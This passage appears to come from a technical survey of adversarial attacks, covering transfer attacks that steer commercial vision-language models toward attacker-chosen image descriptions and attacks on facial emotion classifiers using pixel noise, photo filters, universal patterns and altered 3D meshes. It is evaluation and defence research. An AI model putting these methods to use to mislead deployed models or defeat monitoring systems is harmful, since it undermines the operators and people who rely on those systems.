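Zhao, Li and colleagues designed M-Attack-V2 after finding that M-Attack's gradients were almost unrelated from one step to the next. Even when the target crop stayed the same, the similarity between the gradients of two source crops fell below 0.1 once the crops overlapped by less than 80%. The researchers attribute this to the encoder's fixed grid of patches. Moving a crop by a few pixels changes what falls inside every patch, which changes the gradient. Randomly cropping the target adds a second problem, because a crop may leave out the main object and so change the goal of that step.

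M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of ten source crops per step. The paper bounds the variance of this average by

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single crop's gradient, $K$ the number of crops and $\bar\rho$ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean gradient. With ten uncorrelated crops, the variance falls to a tenth. With a correlation of 0.1 it falls only to 19%, so extra crops bring diminishing returns.

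The attack replaces the aggressive target crops with mild ones that keep at least 90% of the image, and adds two similar images from COCO as secondary targets. It also uses the Adam optimiser, as VMA does. The surrogates are four CLIP encoders with patch sizes of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Together these changes raised the similarity between successive gradients from almost zero to about 0.2.

The main experiment used 100 pairs of source and target images, 300 steps and a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the limit in many white-box tests. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged whether each answer matched the target closely enough to count as a success. The table gives targeted success rates on six commercial models, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

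| Model | M-Attack, 16/255 | V2, 4/255 | V2, 8/255 | V2, 16/255 | V2, 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 13% | 44% | 60% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 20% | 51% | 61% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 19% | 49% | 76% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | – | – | 97% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 57% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 20% | 69% | 95% | 88% |

The results with 1,000 pairs are more reliable than those with 100. With 100 pairs, a success rate near 60% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and repeated experiments in the paper differ by even more. For example, GPT-6 Luna's rate at 16/255 is 76% in the main comparison but 58% in the experiment that varied the budget. With 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 still beat M-Attack on all five models.

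Adding two other kinds of surrogate, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B and the image-only encoder DINOv2, raised the attack's success rate from 60% to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Testing with only CLIP encoders as surrogates can therefore underestimate a model's vulnerability.

"Success" is defined much more loosely here than in the white-box captioning tests, which required an exact match. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the judge counted 97% of answers as successes, but only 48% contained all the keywords people had assigned to the target. On GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 60% and 20%. GPT-6.1 Sol was both the judge and one of the attacked models, which is a weakness, although the keywords provide a partial check.

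The paper also tests older models, with GPT-4o as the judge. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 96% to 100% of cases on GPT-5, depending on the reasoning setting, 97% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 67% on Claude 3.7. The improvement on GPT-5 was small because the older M-Attack had already reached 93% to 98%. The paper shows example responses from Claude 4.0 but gives no success rate for it.

Newer models were not consistently harder to mislead. The success rate fell from nearly 100% on GPT-5 to about 60% on two of the GPT-6 models, but rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The change of judge makes the exact differences uncertain. Even so, a result for one model does not reliably predict results for later models from the same company.

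Reasoning about the image gave little protection. OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons, gave an answer close to the target in 98% of cases. It sometimes answered with little or no visible reasoning. In one example it described the central area as uncertain and zoomed in to inspect it, but its final answer was still close to the target. Zhao, Li and colleagues point out that reasoning in text does not change the visual features that the encoder supplies. Zooming produces a new view, but the attack had optimised the perturbation over many random crops, so the enlarged region may well have carried the same false content.

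### Matching several layers, or targeting what the caption describes

SGHA-Attack makes the target less dependent on a single picture. A text-to-image model generates a pool of images from a target sentence, and the attack keeps the five closest to the sentence, as measured by the surrogate. It then moves the photograph's embedding towards a weighted mix of the five. Several pictures of a man flying a kite, for example, share the man and the kite but have different backgrounds, so the attack is less likely to reproduce an irrelevant detail.

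SGHA-Attack also matches embeddings at several depths inside the encoder. Wang, Luo and colleagues argue that matching only the final layer can overfit to the surrogate, because another encoder may compute its final embedding differently. At each chosen layer, the attack compares the two images using a summary of each whole image and the average of its patches. Because the patches are averaged, objects don't have to be in the same place in both images.

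Wang, Luo and colleagues added their method to M-Attack and tested the combination on commercial models, using 100 image–text pairs and three CLIP surrogates. At 16/255, targeted success was 79% on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 and 26% on Claude 3.5, compared with 47%, 45% and 7% for M-Attack alone. At 8/255, with fewer steps, success dropped to 20%, 8% and 3%. Zhao, Li and colleagues reported a success rate above 90% for M-Attack on GPT-4o, so the two papers' rates are not comparable.

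Zhao, Li and colleagues also ran SGHA-Attack on the six newer models in the table and got success rates of only 1% to 4%. The generated target images were not public, so they used the original target image instead. This removed one of the method's main features, so the result is weak evidence about how the full attack would perform.

The Grounding-Driven Attack, by contrast, is untargeted. It first gets a short description of the photograph from a captioning model, then uses CLIP to locate the regions that match the description and puts most of the perturbation there. The optimiser pushes the image's embedding away from the description and from the clean image, and pushes individual patches away from the objects the description names.

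The attack used three CLIP surrogates and random changes to the input during optimisation. It succeeded on 80% of images with GPT-4o, 67% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% with GPT-5.4. The strongest of the three earlier attacks it was compared with reached 64%, 59% and 64%. These rates do not measure whether an attacker could choose the false description.

The method treats its 8/255 budget as an average over the image. It allows a base level of 1.6/255 everywhere and concentrates the rest on the described regions. If those regions covered a quarter of the image and shared the rest evenly, their limit would be about 27/255. A fair comparison with an ordinary 8/255 attack would need to report the largest change as well as the average.

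### Why transfer fails

Dissimilar encoders are the most obvious obstacle. In tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, the 2023 image-to-image method produced the target description in 61% to 84% of cases on five open models at 8/255. The rate was 16% on a sixth, LLaVA-NeXT, and zero on the three commercial models, even at 16/255. The open-model tests appear to have used surrogates matched to the size of each victim's encoder, which would explain much of the difference.

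Transfer can also work better in one direction than in the other. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on older models that retrieve captions for images. Attacks computed on a CLIP encoder succeeded 84% of the time on another CLIP encoder but 32% on ALBEF, which has a different design. Attacks computed on ALBEF succeeded 62% of the time on the first CLIP encoder. These attacks changed a word of the text as well as the image, and in a separate test the image change alone was much weaker. Captioning measures the effect of image perturbations more cleanly because only the image changes. Perturbations computed on ALBEF at 2/255 lowered BLIP's CIDEr score from 133 to 105, which is a real loss of accuracy but far from control over the caption.

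Models may also rely on different parts of the same photograph. Zhang and colleagues compared the fifth of patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5 when it answered. Of the patches in either set, 11% were in both, which is what two random selections would give, even though LLaVA-1.5 is built on a CLIP encoder. The overlap was 22% when the regions were chosen by how well they matched a text description of the image. Attention maps are only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but the result helps explain why a perturbation can disturb the encoder without changing the caption.

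The target image also matters. In Zhao, Li and colleagues' examples, successful attacks tended to use uncluttered targets with the main object near the centre. A cluttered street scene has no single object that all the surrogates recognise as the main one, and a random crop may contain only background. Testers should include both simple and cluttered targets and report the results separately, since a set of clean product photographs could inflate the success rate.

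Finally, the service may change the image before the model receives it. Suppose it halves the image's width and height by averaging each 2×2 block of pixels. Changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 to a block's four red values would average to zero, while a change of +8 to all four would survive in full. Resizing can also move objects relative to the encoder's patch grid, and gradients are very sensitive to that alignment. Using random crops and resizing during optimisation favours perturbations that survive such changes, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

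M-Attack-V2's published tests cover JPEG compression at quality 75, which barely affected the attack's success on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 but reduced it from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests don't cover resizing, so a tester should submit each image at several sizes, including the size used to compute the perturbation, before attributing a failed attack to the model.

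## Testing a facial emotion classifier against small pixel changes

A facial emotion classifier is simpler to test than a captioning model because it gives a score to each label in a fixed list, usually of seven. The tester can use these scores to see how close the classifier is to an error, and needs no judge to compare sentences. Adv-Emotion (2021) was an early attack designed for facial expressions. Many later studies use general methods such as FGSM and PGD and compute a separate perturbation for each face.

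These attacks work well on undefended classifiers. It is harder to tell whether expression classifiers are unusually easy to attack, and whether the proposed defences would work against an attacker who knew about them.

### One face, from the clean crop to the new label

The test should start with a face that the classifier reads correctly, because otherwise an error that was already there could be counted as a success for the attack. Classifiers misread many faces even without an attack. *ResEmoteNet* (2024) describes a network that matched the given label for 94.8% of test faces in RAF-DB, a widely used collection of everyday face photographs, but only 79.8% in FER2013 and 72.9% in the seven-class version of AffectNet. Some FER2013 images have the wrong label, and some contain no face.

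Suppose a classifier labels a 224 × 224 crop as neutral, with sadness scoring slightly lower. The table gives the classifier's scores and probabilities before and after an attack that changes every pixel value by one level.

| Class | Clean score | Clean probability | Perturbed score | Perturbed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.1 | 38.5% | 1.8 | 28.2% |
| Sadness | 1.9 | 31.5% | 2.2 | 42.1% |
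| Anger | 0.6 | 8.6% | 0.6 | 8.5% |
| Fear | 0.4 | 7.0% | 0.4 | 7.0% |
| Disgust | 0.3 | 6.4% | 0.3 | 6.3% |
| Surprise | 0.1 | 5.2% | 0.1 | 5.2% |
| Happiness | −0.5 | 2.9% | −0.5 | 2.8% |

To turn neutral into sadness, the attacker has to raise the gap between the two scores, $z_{\text{sad}} - z_{\text{neu}}$, from −0.2 to above zero. A single targeted FGSM step on this gap moves each of the 150,528 pixel values by one level:

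$$\delta = \tfrac{1}{255}\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x (z_{\text{sad}} - z_{\text{neu}})\big)$$

If the average size of the gradient is 0.001, as in the earlier example of a weighted sum, the gap grows by 150,528 × 1/255 × 0.001, or about 0.6. For simplicity, the table subtracts half of this from the neutral score, adds half to the sadness score and leaves the other scores unchanged. Sadness now leads by 0.4, so the label changes from neutral to sadness.

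One level is the smallest change an ordinary image file can store. The score for happiness starts 2.6 below the score for neutral, so at the same rate the attacker would need to change every pixel value by five levels to make the classifier choose happiness. A success rate averaged over all possible targets would hide this difference.

An attacker who accepts any wrong label can use the classifier's ordinary loss, whose gradient is

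$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k=y]\big)\,\nabla_x z_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and the bracketed indicator is 1 for the correct class $y$ and 0 for the others. For the clean face, the weight on neutral is 0.385 − 1 = −0.615 and the weight on sadness is +0.315. The attack pushes neutral down and the other six classes up, with about half of the upward push going to sadness. Untargeted attacks often end at the runner-up because it gets the largest upward push.

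The last step is to save the perturbed face without compression, reload it and classify the reloaded copy, which tests whether an image file can mislead the classifier. In this example, changing every pixel value by about a third of a level would close the gap while the software stores the values as decimals, but saving the image would round the change away. The attacker could get a similar effect by changing about a third of the values by a whole level.

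Targeted PGD can run fast enough to perturb live video. *AdaptaFace* (2026) uses it to help people control a device with facial gestures, perturbing each frame so that the recogniser detects the intended gesture. It computes the perturbation on a proxy model and runs only a few iterations to keep up with the camera. An attacker could use the same procedure on a live emotion classifier.

### Are expressions easier to attack than objects?

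There are two reasons to expect small pixel changes to mislead a facial emotion classifier. A sad face and a neutral one may differ only slightly around the mouth and brows, while a cat and a lorry differ almost everywhere. Annotators also disagree, so the training data can contain nearly identical faces with different labels. A network that fits all of those labels has to draw the boundaries between emotions very close to some of the faces.

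Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attack Can Benefit*, used this second effect to find labelling errors. They trained a classifier until it closely fitted its labels, including the wrong ones. They then attacked every training face with untargeted PGD at a budget of 1/255 and counted the steps until the prediction no longer matched the given label. They treated faces that flipped after only a few steps as possibly mislabelled. Because this method can flag rare expressions as labelling errors, they handled common and rare classes separately.

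Cleaning the data with the attack-based filter alone raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, from 60.3% to 63.4% on AffectNet-7 and from 86.9% to 88.0% on RAF-DB. The full method, which also rebalanced the classes and relabelled the suspect faces, reached 65.6% and 89.3%. Discarding faces at random would probably not have helped, so the filter's gains are fairly good evidence that the classifier's predictions flip more easily on mislabelled faces than on others. The evidence is indirect, because the gains don't show how many of the suspect faces had wrong labels.

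Mislabelled faces in FER2013 make it harder to judge whether an attack succeeded. If a perturbation changes the classifier's prediction from the wrong label to a different one, the new prediction may be correct. A tester can reduce this problem by using FERPlus, which relabels FER2013 using votes from several annotators, and keeping only faces on which most of them agreed.

The effect matters most when the pixel changes are very small. Zheng and colleagues chose a limit of 1/255 because larger changes made it harder to tell mislabelled faces from correctly labelled ones. Presumably, the classifier's predictions for clear expressions began to flip as well. At 8/255, an undefended classifier may misread both mislabelled and correctly labelled faces.

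These results don't show that emotion recognition is easier to attack than object recognition. Zheng and colleagues' method also improved accuracy by about 1 to 2.5 percentage points on a set of object photographs with deliberately corrupted labels, so the link between bad labels and vulnerability is not limited to faces. Object classifiers often have hundreds of labels, including closely related dog breeds, so there are many more nearby errors that an untargeted attack can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues had already shown, using a one-level perturbation on GoogLeNet, that an object classifier can be just as sensitive.

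A fair comparison would use the same architecture, image size, attack and budget for both tasks, and match images by how far the correct class leads the runner-up. None of the face studies discussed here did this. A tester can still sort faces by this lead before the attack and report each group separately. If most of the changed labels come from faces like the neutral one above, the tester learns less about the classifier than if it labels clear smiles as anger.

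### Voting among several classifiers

Small perturbations can also mislead a majority vote among several classifiers. In *Accuracy is not enough*, Elsheikh, Mohamed and colleagues (2024) combined three networks by majority vote and attacked them with FGSM at five levels, labelled A to E. Before the attack, the ensemble's accuracy was 99.3% on CK+, 87% on a dataset they call RafD, and 99% on JAFFE. As the perturbation grew, accuracy fell by 59.72%, 42.53% and 48.49% respectively.

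These falls are probably relative rather than in percentage points. Relative falls would leave accuracies of almost exactly 40%, 50% and 51%, and three round numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence. Subtracting the falls as percentage points would leave 39.6%, 44.5% and 50.5%. If the falls are relative, accuracy dropped by about 59, 37 and 48 percentage points.

The name RafD is also ambiguous. Elsheikh and colleagues expand it as "Real-world Affective Face", which describes RAF-DB, but RaFD is the usual abbreviation for the Radboud Faces Database, a set of posed laboratory photographs. An accuracy of 87% is typical of RAF-DB. CK+ and JAFFE also contain posed expressions, so the near-perfect clean scores on both are weak evidence of how well the ensemble would classify expressions outside a laboratory.

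Elsheikh and colleagues conclude that voting makes the system more robust than its individual members, even though the ensemble's accuracy fell so far. Some benefit is plausible. Suppose an attack misleads each of three classifiers independently on 40% of faces, and wrong votes always agree. The majority is then wrong on 35% of faces (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³). If the attack misleads each classifier on 60% of faces, the majority is wrong on 65%, so voting slightly lowers accuracy. In practice, voting may work better than this because wrong votes can split between labels, but the same perturbation often misleads several networks at once, which weakens the defense.

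How much the experiment says about voting depends on whose gradient the attack used. A perturbation computed on one member has to transfer to at least one other to win the vote. An attacker who knows about the vote would add the three losses together and compute a single perturbation against all of them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L_1(x+\delta, y) + L_2(x+\delta, y) + L_3(x+\delta, y)$$

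This is almost the same calculation that transfer attacks on captioning models use when they average over several surrogates. A single FGSM step is a weak attack, so a proper test of the ensemble would use PGD on the combined loss. It would also report epsilon as a number, because a fall from level A to level E can't be compared with a result at 8/255.

Combining networks doesn't guarantee protection. *Deep Learning for Robust Facial Expression Recognition* (Agustin, Purwidiantoro and Rahmadi, 2024) compares the small network MobileNetV2 with a larger model that adds features from two other networks. In the paper's examples, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.01 changed both models' answers, and changing a single pixel misled only the larger model. The larger model was also less accurate on clean CK+ faces, at 88.3% compared with 97.0% for MobileNetV2. A handful of faces can't establish which design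 is more robust, but the extra networks clearly didn't help with these.

### Training on perturbed faces

Adversarial training is a more direct defence. The developer perturbs training images, keeps their correct labels and teaches the classifier to answer correctly anyway. In the formulation by Mądry and colleagues, the training procedure looks for weights that do well against the worst perturbation within the budget:

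$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximum depends on the current weights $\theta$, so the developer has to compute new perturbations throughout training, which takes a lot of computing time. Agustin and colleagues saved time by computing FGSM and one-pixel perturbations once, storing them and retraining MobileNetV2 on the clean and altered faces together. But the stored perturbations were computed for the old weights, and the retrained model may have new weaknesses that these perturbations don't expose.

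In the clearest test, the retrained model still classified a happy face as happy under FGSM with an epsilon of 0.03, but classified it as angry, with high confidence, at 0.04. With pixel values from 0 to 1, these are changes of about 8 and 10 levels on the 0–255 scale. Mistaking happiness for anger is a more serious error than confusing neutral with sadness, but this test used only one face. FGSM also takes only one step, so PGD, which takes several, might have found the error at a smaller epsilon.

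The paper's main result is a rise in accuracy from 96.95% to 98.81%, but this does not measure accuracy under attack with a stated limit on the size of the pixel changes. The two figures also appear to come from different test sets. 96.95% matches 191 correct answers out of 197, about a fifth of the 981 CK+ images. 98.81% is impossible with 197 faces but matches 582 out of 589, about a fifth of the dataset after adding two altered copies of every image. If the researchers split the data after adding the copies, many test faces had near-duplicates in the training set, which would make the second score too high.

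Agustin and colleagues also report that the model kept its answer on a face from outside CK+ at very high epsilon values. They treat this as a sign of robustness, but the attack was probably faulty, because a large enough epsilon lets an attacker replace the face entirely. The next step would be to run PGD with several random starts and confirm that accuracy falls towards zero as epsilon grows.

FAAT, an attention-aware form of adversarial training for facial expressions, reports an improvement of up to 18% against PGD. This is the best result, and what it means for accuracy depends on the starting point and on whether the 18% is relative or in percentage points. If ordinary training left 40% accuracy under attack, a relative improvement of 18% would give 47%, while 18 percentage points would give 58%. A test adapted to FAAT would compute PGD on the FAAT-trained weights, use more steps than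 training did, and add a loss term that draws the model's attention away from the parts of the face it relies on.

Directing models' attention to the face can give them a shared weakness. *SRED*, a thesis from Queen's University on emotion detection for driver assistance, tested ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 on three datasets. The models had either standard training or training that guided their attention to facial landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The attacks were FGSM, PGD and BIM, which repeats the FGSM step several times.

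Perturbations computed on attention-masked models were especially damaging to other models trained the same way. MobileNetV2's accuracy on KDEF, a set of posed faces with seven expressions, fell from 74.11% to 7.77%. Random guessing among seven equally common labels would give about 14%, so the perturbations were pushing the model away from the right answers rather than just making its predictions random. This result comes closer to an adapted attack than most, because the surrogate model used the defender's training method. It suggests that keeping a model's weights secret offers limited protection if an attacker can reproduce its training method.

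### Diffusion classifiers

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Diffusion Classifier with Adaptive Margin Discrepancy Training for Facial Expression Recognition*, replaced the usual classifier with a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The system, EmoDC, adds random noise to the face and asks the generator to predict that noise, once for each label. Each request includes a description such as "A photo of a disgusted facial expression". The right description should make the noise easier to predict, so the label with the smallest prediction error wins:

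$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_c \; \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta} \, \big\| \hat{\eta}_\theta(x_t, t, c) - \eta \big\|_2^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the added noise, $x_t$ is the noisy face at noise level $t$, and $\hat{\eta}_\theta$ is the generator's prediction for label $c$. Training makes the prediction error small for the correct label and larger for a wrong one. The defence uses a generator because it has to account for the whole face and so should rely less on incidental patterns that predict the label.

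The researchers compared EmoDC with three strong conventional classifiers on the RAF-DB test set of 3,068 faces, using three attacks. Square attack changes square regions using only the model's outputs, and was limited to 50 queries per face. Pixle rearranges pixels. APGD is a self-adjusting version of PGD, and its perturbations were limited to an overall length of 0.5. The table gives accuracy, using the better-performing of two EmoDC versions. The last column estimates how many correctly classified faces became misclassified under APGD, assuming the attack didn't correct any wrong answers.

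| Model | Clean | Square | Pixle | APGD | Correct faces flipped by APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APViT | 92.0% | 69.6% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 82% |
| POSTER | 92.1% | 71.2% | 69.8% | 33.8% | 63% |
| POSTER++ | 92.2% | 71.1% | 72.5% | 26.1% | 72% |
| EmoDC | 89.2% | 82.7% | 87.1% | 72.3% | 19% |

The damage to the conventional classifiers is striking because the APGD perturbation was so small. On a 224 × 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 typically changes each value by about a third of a level on the 0–255 scale, though some values may have changed much more. Random noise with a typical strength of 10 levels, about 30 times larger, reduced APViT's accuracy by only about one percentage point.

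Of the three conventional models, APViT performed best under heavy random noise but worst under APGD. At a noise strength of 50 levels, its accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 46.2% for POSTER and 35.7% for POSTER++.

EmoDC was about three percentage points less accurate than the other models on unaltered images, but it kept far more of its accuracy under attack. In the one-step form used for these tests, it took 29.5 milliseconds per face on a fast graphics card, compared with 5 to 15 milliseconds for the conventional models. It can still process about 34 faces a second.

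The comparison probably makes EmoDC look more robust than it is, because Dong and colleagues used the same standard attack settings for every model and describe no attack adapted to a diffusion classifier. Fifty queries is very few for Square attack, since recent black-box methods can need several hundred. EmoDC also adds random noise, so a gradient computed with one draw of noise may not work against the draw used to classify the face. An adapted attack would average gradients over many draws, much as M-Attack-V2 averages them over crops.

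The choice of loss may matter too. The prediction errors for different labels can be very close, and in a related version of the training, the best margin between right and wrong labels was only 0.0005. If the attack software treated such errors as ordinary class scores, softmax would make all seven labels almost equally likely. The attack would then push towards all six wrong labels about equally, by the gradient formula above, instead of concentrating on the nearest one. An adapted attack would compare the correct label with the nearest wrong one. EmoDC's 72.3% is best read as an upper limit on its accuracy at this budget, since a better attack could only lower it.

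## Testing emotion recognition against filters, reusable patterns and altered 3D faces

An attacker can mislead an emotion classifier with ordinary photo filters, one noise pattern reused on many faces, or small movements of the points in a 3D scan, instead of adding new pixel noise to each photograph. The limit on pixel changes used for PGD is a poor guide to these attacks, because it does little to show whether a filtered photograph looks natural and doesn't apply to 3D scans. Researchers proposed the filters and the reusable pattern to hide emotions from unwanted software, but the same methods could defeat a monitoring system.

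### Searching for a sequence of filters

Baia, Biondi and colleagues (2022), in *Lie to Me*, used ten filters modelled on Instagram's. Clarendon, for example, brightens the image, and Gingham gives it a vintage look. Each filter has an intensity, which controls changes such as contrast and saturation, and a strength $s$, which blends the filtered image $f(x)$ with the original:

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-s)\,x + s\,f(x)$$

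If a filter at full strength raises a red value from 120 to 180, then at a strength of 0.5 it raises the value to 150. This change of 30 levels is nearly four times what a budget of 8/255 allows. The change may be easy to see, but people are used to filtered photographs and may not find it suspicious.

To choose the filters, Baia and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. It needs only the classifier's label, with no scores or gradients:

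1. Start with ten random sequences of three, four or five filters.
2. Make new sequences by joining parts of existing ones, sometimes swapping in a different filter.
3. Adjust the intensities and strengths in an inner search, with five variations in each of three rounds.
4. Compare the old and new sequences, keep the best ten, and repeat for ten generations.

The search tries to make two quantities as small as possible:

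$$\{\,1-A,\;\; 1-\text{SSIM}\,\}$$

$A$ is 1 if the label has changed and 0 if it hasn't, so for a single photograph it doesn't show whether a face is close to being misread. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. It mainly helps the search choose the least altered image among those that already change the label.

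The search has to be run again for every photograph. *One-for-Many* (Baia, 2023), a thesis, reports 18 to 22 seconds per generation, or three to four minutes for all ten. This is manageable for a profile picture but far too slow for live video. Each search can use up to 1,610 queries, with ten for the initial sequences and 160 for each generation.

The attack was tested on 80 faces that a MobileNetV2 classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier was trained on AffectNet, with contempt added to the usual seven labels. The attack misled it on 73 faces (91.25%) with three filters, 75 (93.75%) with four and 77 (96.25%) with five. A difference of four faces is weak evidence that longer sequences work better. Only some happy and fearful faces kept their correct labels.

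The article claims that the results look natural but describes most SSIM scores as "remarkably low", with few above 0.3. Baia's thesis describes the scores from the same experiment as high, with few below 0.7. The article probably plotted 1 − SSIM by mistake. When Baia counted only images with an SSIM of at least 0.8, the success rate fell to between 70% and 75%. No one was asked in the emotion experiments whether the faces looked edited.

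The classifier may also have been an easy target. It was trained on flipped and shifted faces but not on faces with altered colour or brightness, and in Baia's plot the attack's success rate appears to be around 70% after the first generation. A tester should therefore also try random filter sequences of the same length. If they mislead the classifier nearly as often, it is mainly vulnerable to ordinary photo editing, and the search adds little.

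### One pattern for many faces

*AdverFacial* (Low, Tanvy and colleagues, 2022) presents a reusable perturbation designed to hide micro-expressions from software. Micro-expressions are involuntary facial movements that last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second and often occur while a person is trying to conceal an emotion. AdverFacial first condenses each video into a single image that preserves information about movement.

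It then builds one perturbation $\delta$, starting from zero. For each training example $x_i$ that the classifier $F$ still labels as before, it finds the smallest addition that changes the label:

$$\Delta\delta_i = \arg\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad F(x_i+\delta+r) \neq F(x_i)$$

It adds this to $\delta$, shrinks the result if it exceeds the budget, and moves to the next example. It keeps going through the training set until the perturbation misleads the classifier on enough examples.

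A perturbation $\delta$ with two components is enough to show how one pattern can change the labels of two faces. Suppose face A changes label when $\delta^\top(1, 0)$ reaches 1, and face B when $\delta^\top(0.6, 0.8)$ reaches 1. The smallest perturbation that changes A's label is $\delta = (1, 0)$, which brings B's value to 0.6. The smallest addition that also changes B's label is 0.4 × (0.6, 0.8), giving $\delta = (1.24, 0.32)$. This perturbation changes both labels and has a length of 1.28, while either face alone needs a length of only 1.

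In white-box tests on three micro-expression datasets, AdverFacial misled the classifier on 62% to 68% of videos, compared with 19% to 32% for an earlier attack that adds a noisy border. Low and colleagues also tested transfer between two models on one of the datasets, CAS(ME)². A perturbation computed on STCNN misled LEARNet 55% of the time, and one computed on LEARNet misled STCNN 62% of the time.

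These results come from only about 33 to 51 videos per dataset, a fifth of each, so each rate has a margin of error of at least 13 percentage points. Both models in the transfer test were trained on the same dataset, which makes the attack easier than it would be against an unfamiliar commercial system. By comparison, reusable patterns in *Universal Adversarial Spoofing Attacks against Face Recognition* (2021) transferred at most 10% of the time. That task was harder because one image had to pass for many people, while AdverFacial succeeds if the model predicts any wrong emotion.

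The description of AdverFacial also leaves unclear how visible the perturbation is and which videos it works on. It gives the perturbation size as both 0.031 and 2,000, apparently in different measures. It also says the perturbation has three numbers per frame, which would tint the whole frame evenly instead of adding a pattern to the face. And it describes one perturbation as covering all videos "from a specific class". If each emotion needs its own perturbation, users would have to know which emotion they were about to reveal.

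"Universal" can mean that one pattern works on many faces, but Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) seem to use it in *Pri-EMO* for a method that isn't tied to one recognition model. They report success above 95%. A tester should still check whether each face needs its own perturbation.

### Moving points along a 3D face

Some expression classifiers use a 3D scan instead of a photograph. The scan can be a mesh, which models the face as small triangles, or a point cloud, which is a set of points on the face's surface. *ε-Mesh Attack* (Cengiz, Gülşen and colleagues, 2024) places one point at the centre of each triangle and lets the attack move it only within that triangle.

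The attack is white-box and computes new movements for every face. At each step, it takes the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to a point's position and removes the part that would lift the point off the surface:

$$g_s = g - \frac{g^\top n}{n^\top n}\,n$$

Here $n$ is perpendicular to the triangle. If $g = (2, 1, 3)$ and the triangle is horizontal, with $n = (0, 0, 1)$, the point moves in the direction $(2, 1, 0)$. If the point leaves the triangle, the more effective version of the attack returns it to the nearest point inside. Epsilon is the size of the permitted area rather than a pixel budget, and a value of 1 allows the whole triangle.

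Cengiz and colleagues ran the attack for 250 steps against two classifiers, DGCNN and PointNet. The last column of the table gives an estimate of how many correctly classified faces the attack caused each classifier to get wrong, assuming it didn't also correct any of the classifier's original errors.

| Classifier | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct faces misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
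| DGCNN | CoMA | 79.2% | 0.8% | 99% |
| DGCNN | Bosphorus | 69.0% | 0% | 100% |
| DGCNN | FaceWarehouse | 99.0% | 0% | 100% |
| PointNet | CoMA | 71.7% | 0% | 100% |
| PointNet | Bosphorus | 60.7% | 7.1% | 88% |
| PointNet | FaceWarehouse | 89.0% | 1.7% | 98% |

The attack's reported success rates are 99.72% against DGCNN and 97.06% against PointNet. These figures are 100% minus the average accuracy under attack, so they include faces that the classifiers misread before the attack. Counting only faces that were classified correctly before the attack gives averages of about 99.7% and 95.5%. The correction is small here because the attack was strong, but it could be large for a weaker one.

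Bosphorus is the only one of the three datasets labelled entirely with basic emotions. The others mostly use poses such as "mouth open" or "jaw left". PointNet's 88% on Bosphorus is therefore more relevant to emotion recognition than the higher headline figure. Cengiz and colleagues attribute the lower rate to errors in the Bosphorus meshes, which they had to estimate.

Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to zero on every dataset, but it pushed points off the surface of the face. The ε-Mesh attack leaves the surface unchanged and alters only which points represent it. The attacker has to edit the scan before it reaches the classifier, so a person can't carry out the attack just by standing in front of a depth camera. If the system still has the original mesh, it can undo the attack by moving every point back to the centre of its triangle. Otherwise, a tester can estimate the surface, sample new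 points from it and check whether the classifier gives the correct label again.

### Hiding an emotion or defeating a monitor

Misleading emotion recognition to protect privacy is most justified when software analyses faces without permission. *Defending emotional privacy with adversarial machine learning for social good* argues that people need technical protection because some organisations ignore privacy rules. Filters suit someone posting a portrait, since the result can look like an ordinary edited photograph and any wrong label hides the emotion. But finding a filter that works requires repeated access to the classifier, unless an image made to mislead a different classifier also misleads this one. In Baia's tests on object classifiers, 34% to 71% of successful images also misled another network, but the rate for emotion classifiers could be higher or lower.

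A wrong emotion label can also be worse for the person than the right one. In *Lie to Me*, more than half of the neutral faces were labeled sad, and more than half of the surprised faces were labeled fearful. An employer's software might record a calm worker as sad. People who want privacy may prefer that the system detect no emotion at all, which these success rates don't measure.

An attacker trying to defeat a monitoring system has a different advantage, because the perturbation only has to work on the model in use today. With a copy of the model and control of the video feed, the attacker could compute one pattern in advance and add it to every recording. *FED-PsyAU* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists criminal interrogation and psychological counselling as uses for micro-expression recognition. A hidden expression could matter in either setting, and the footage might look normal to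 a reviewer.

AdverFacial's success rate would still make this unreliable for both attackers and people seeking privacy. If AdverFacial hides each micro-expression 68% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of hiding five in a row is about 15%.

### Privacy against retrained and unknown classifiers

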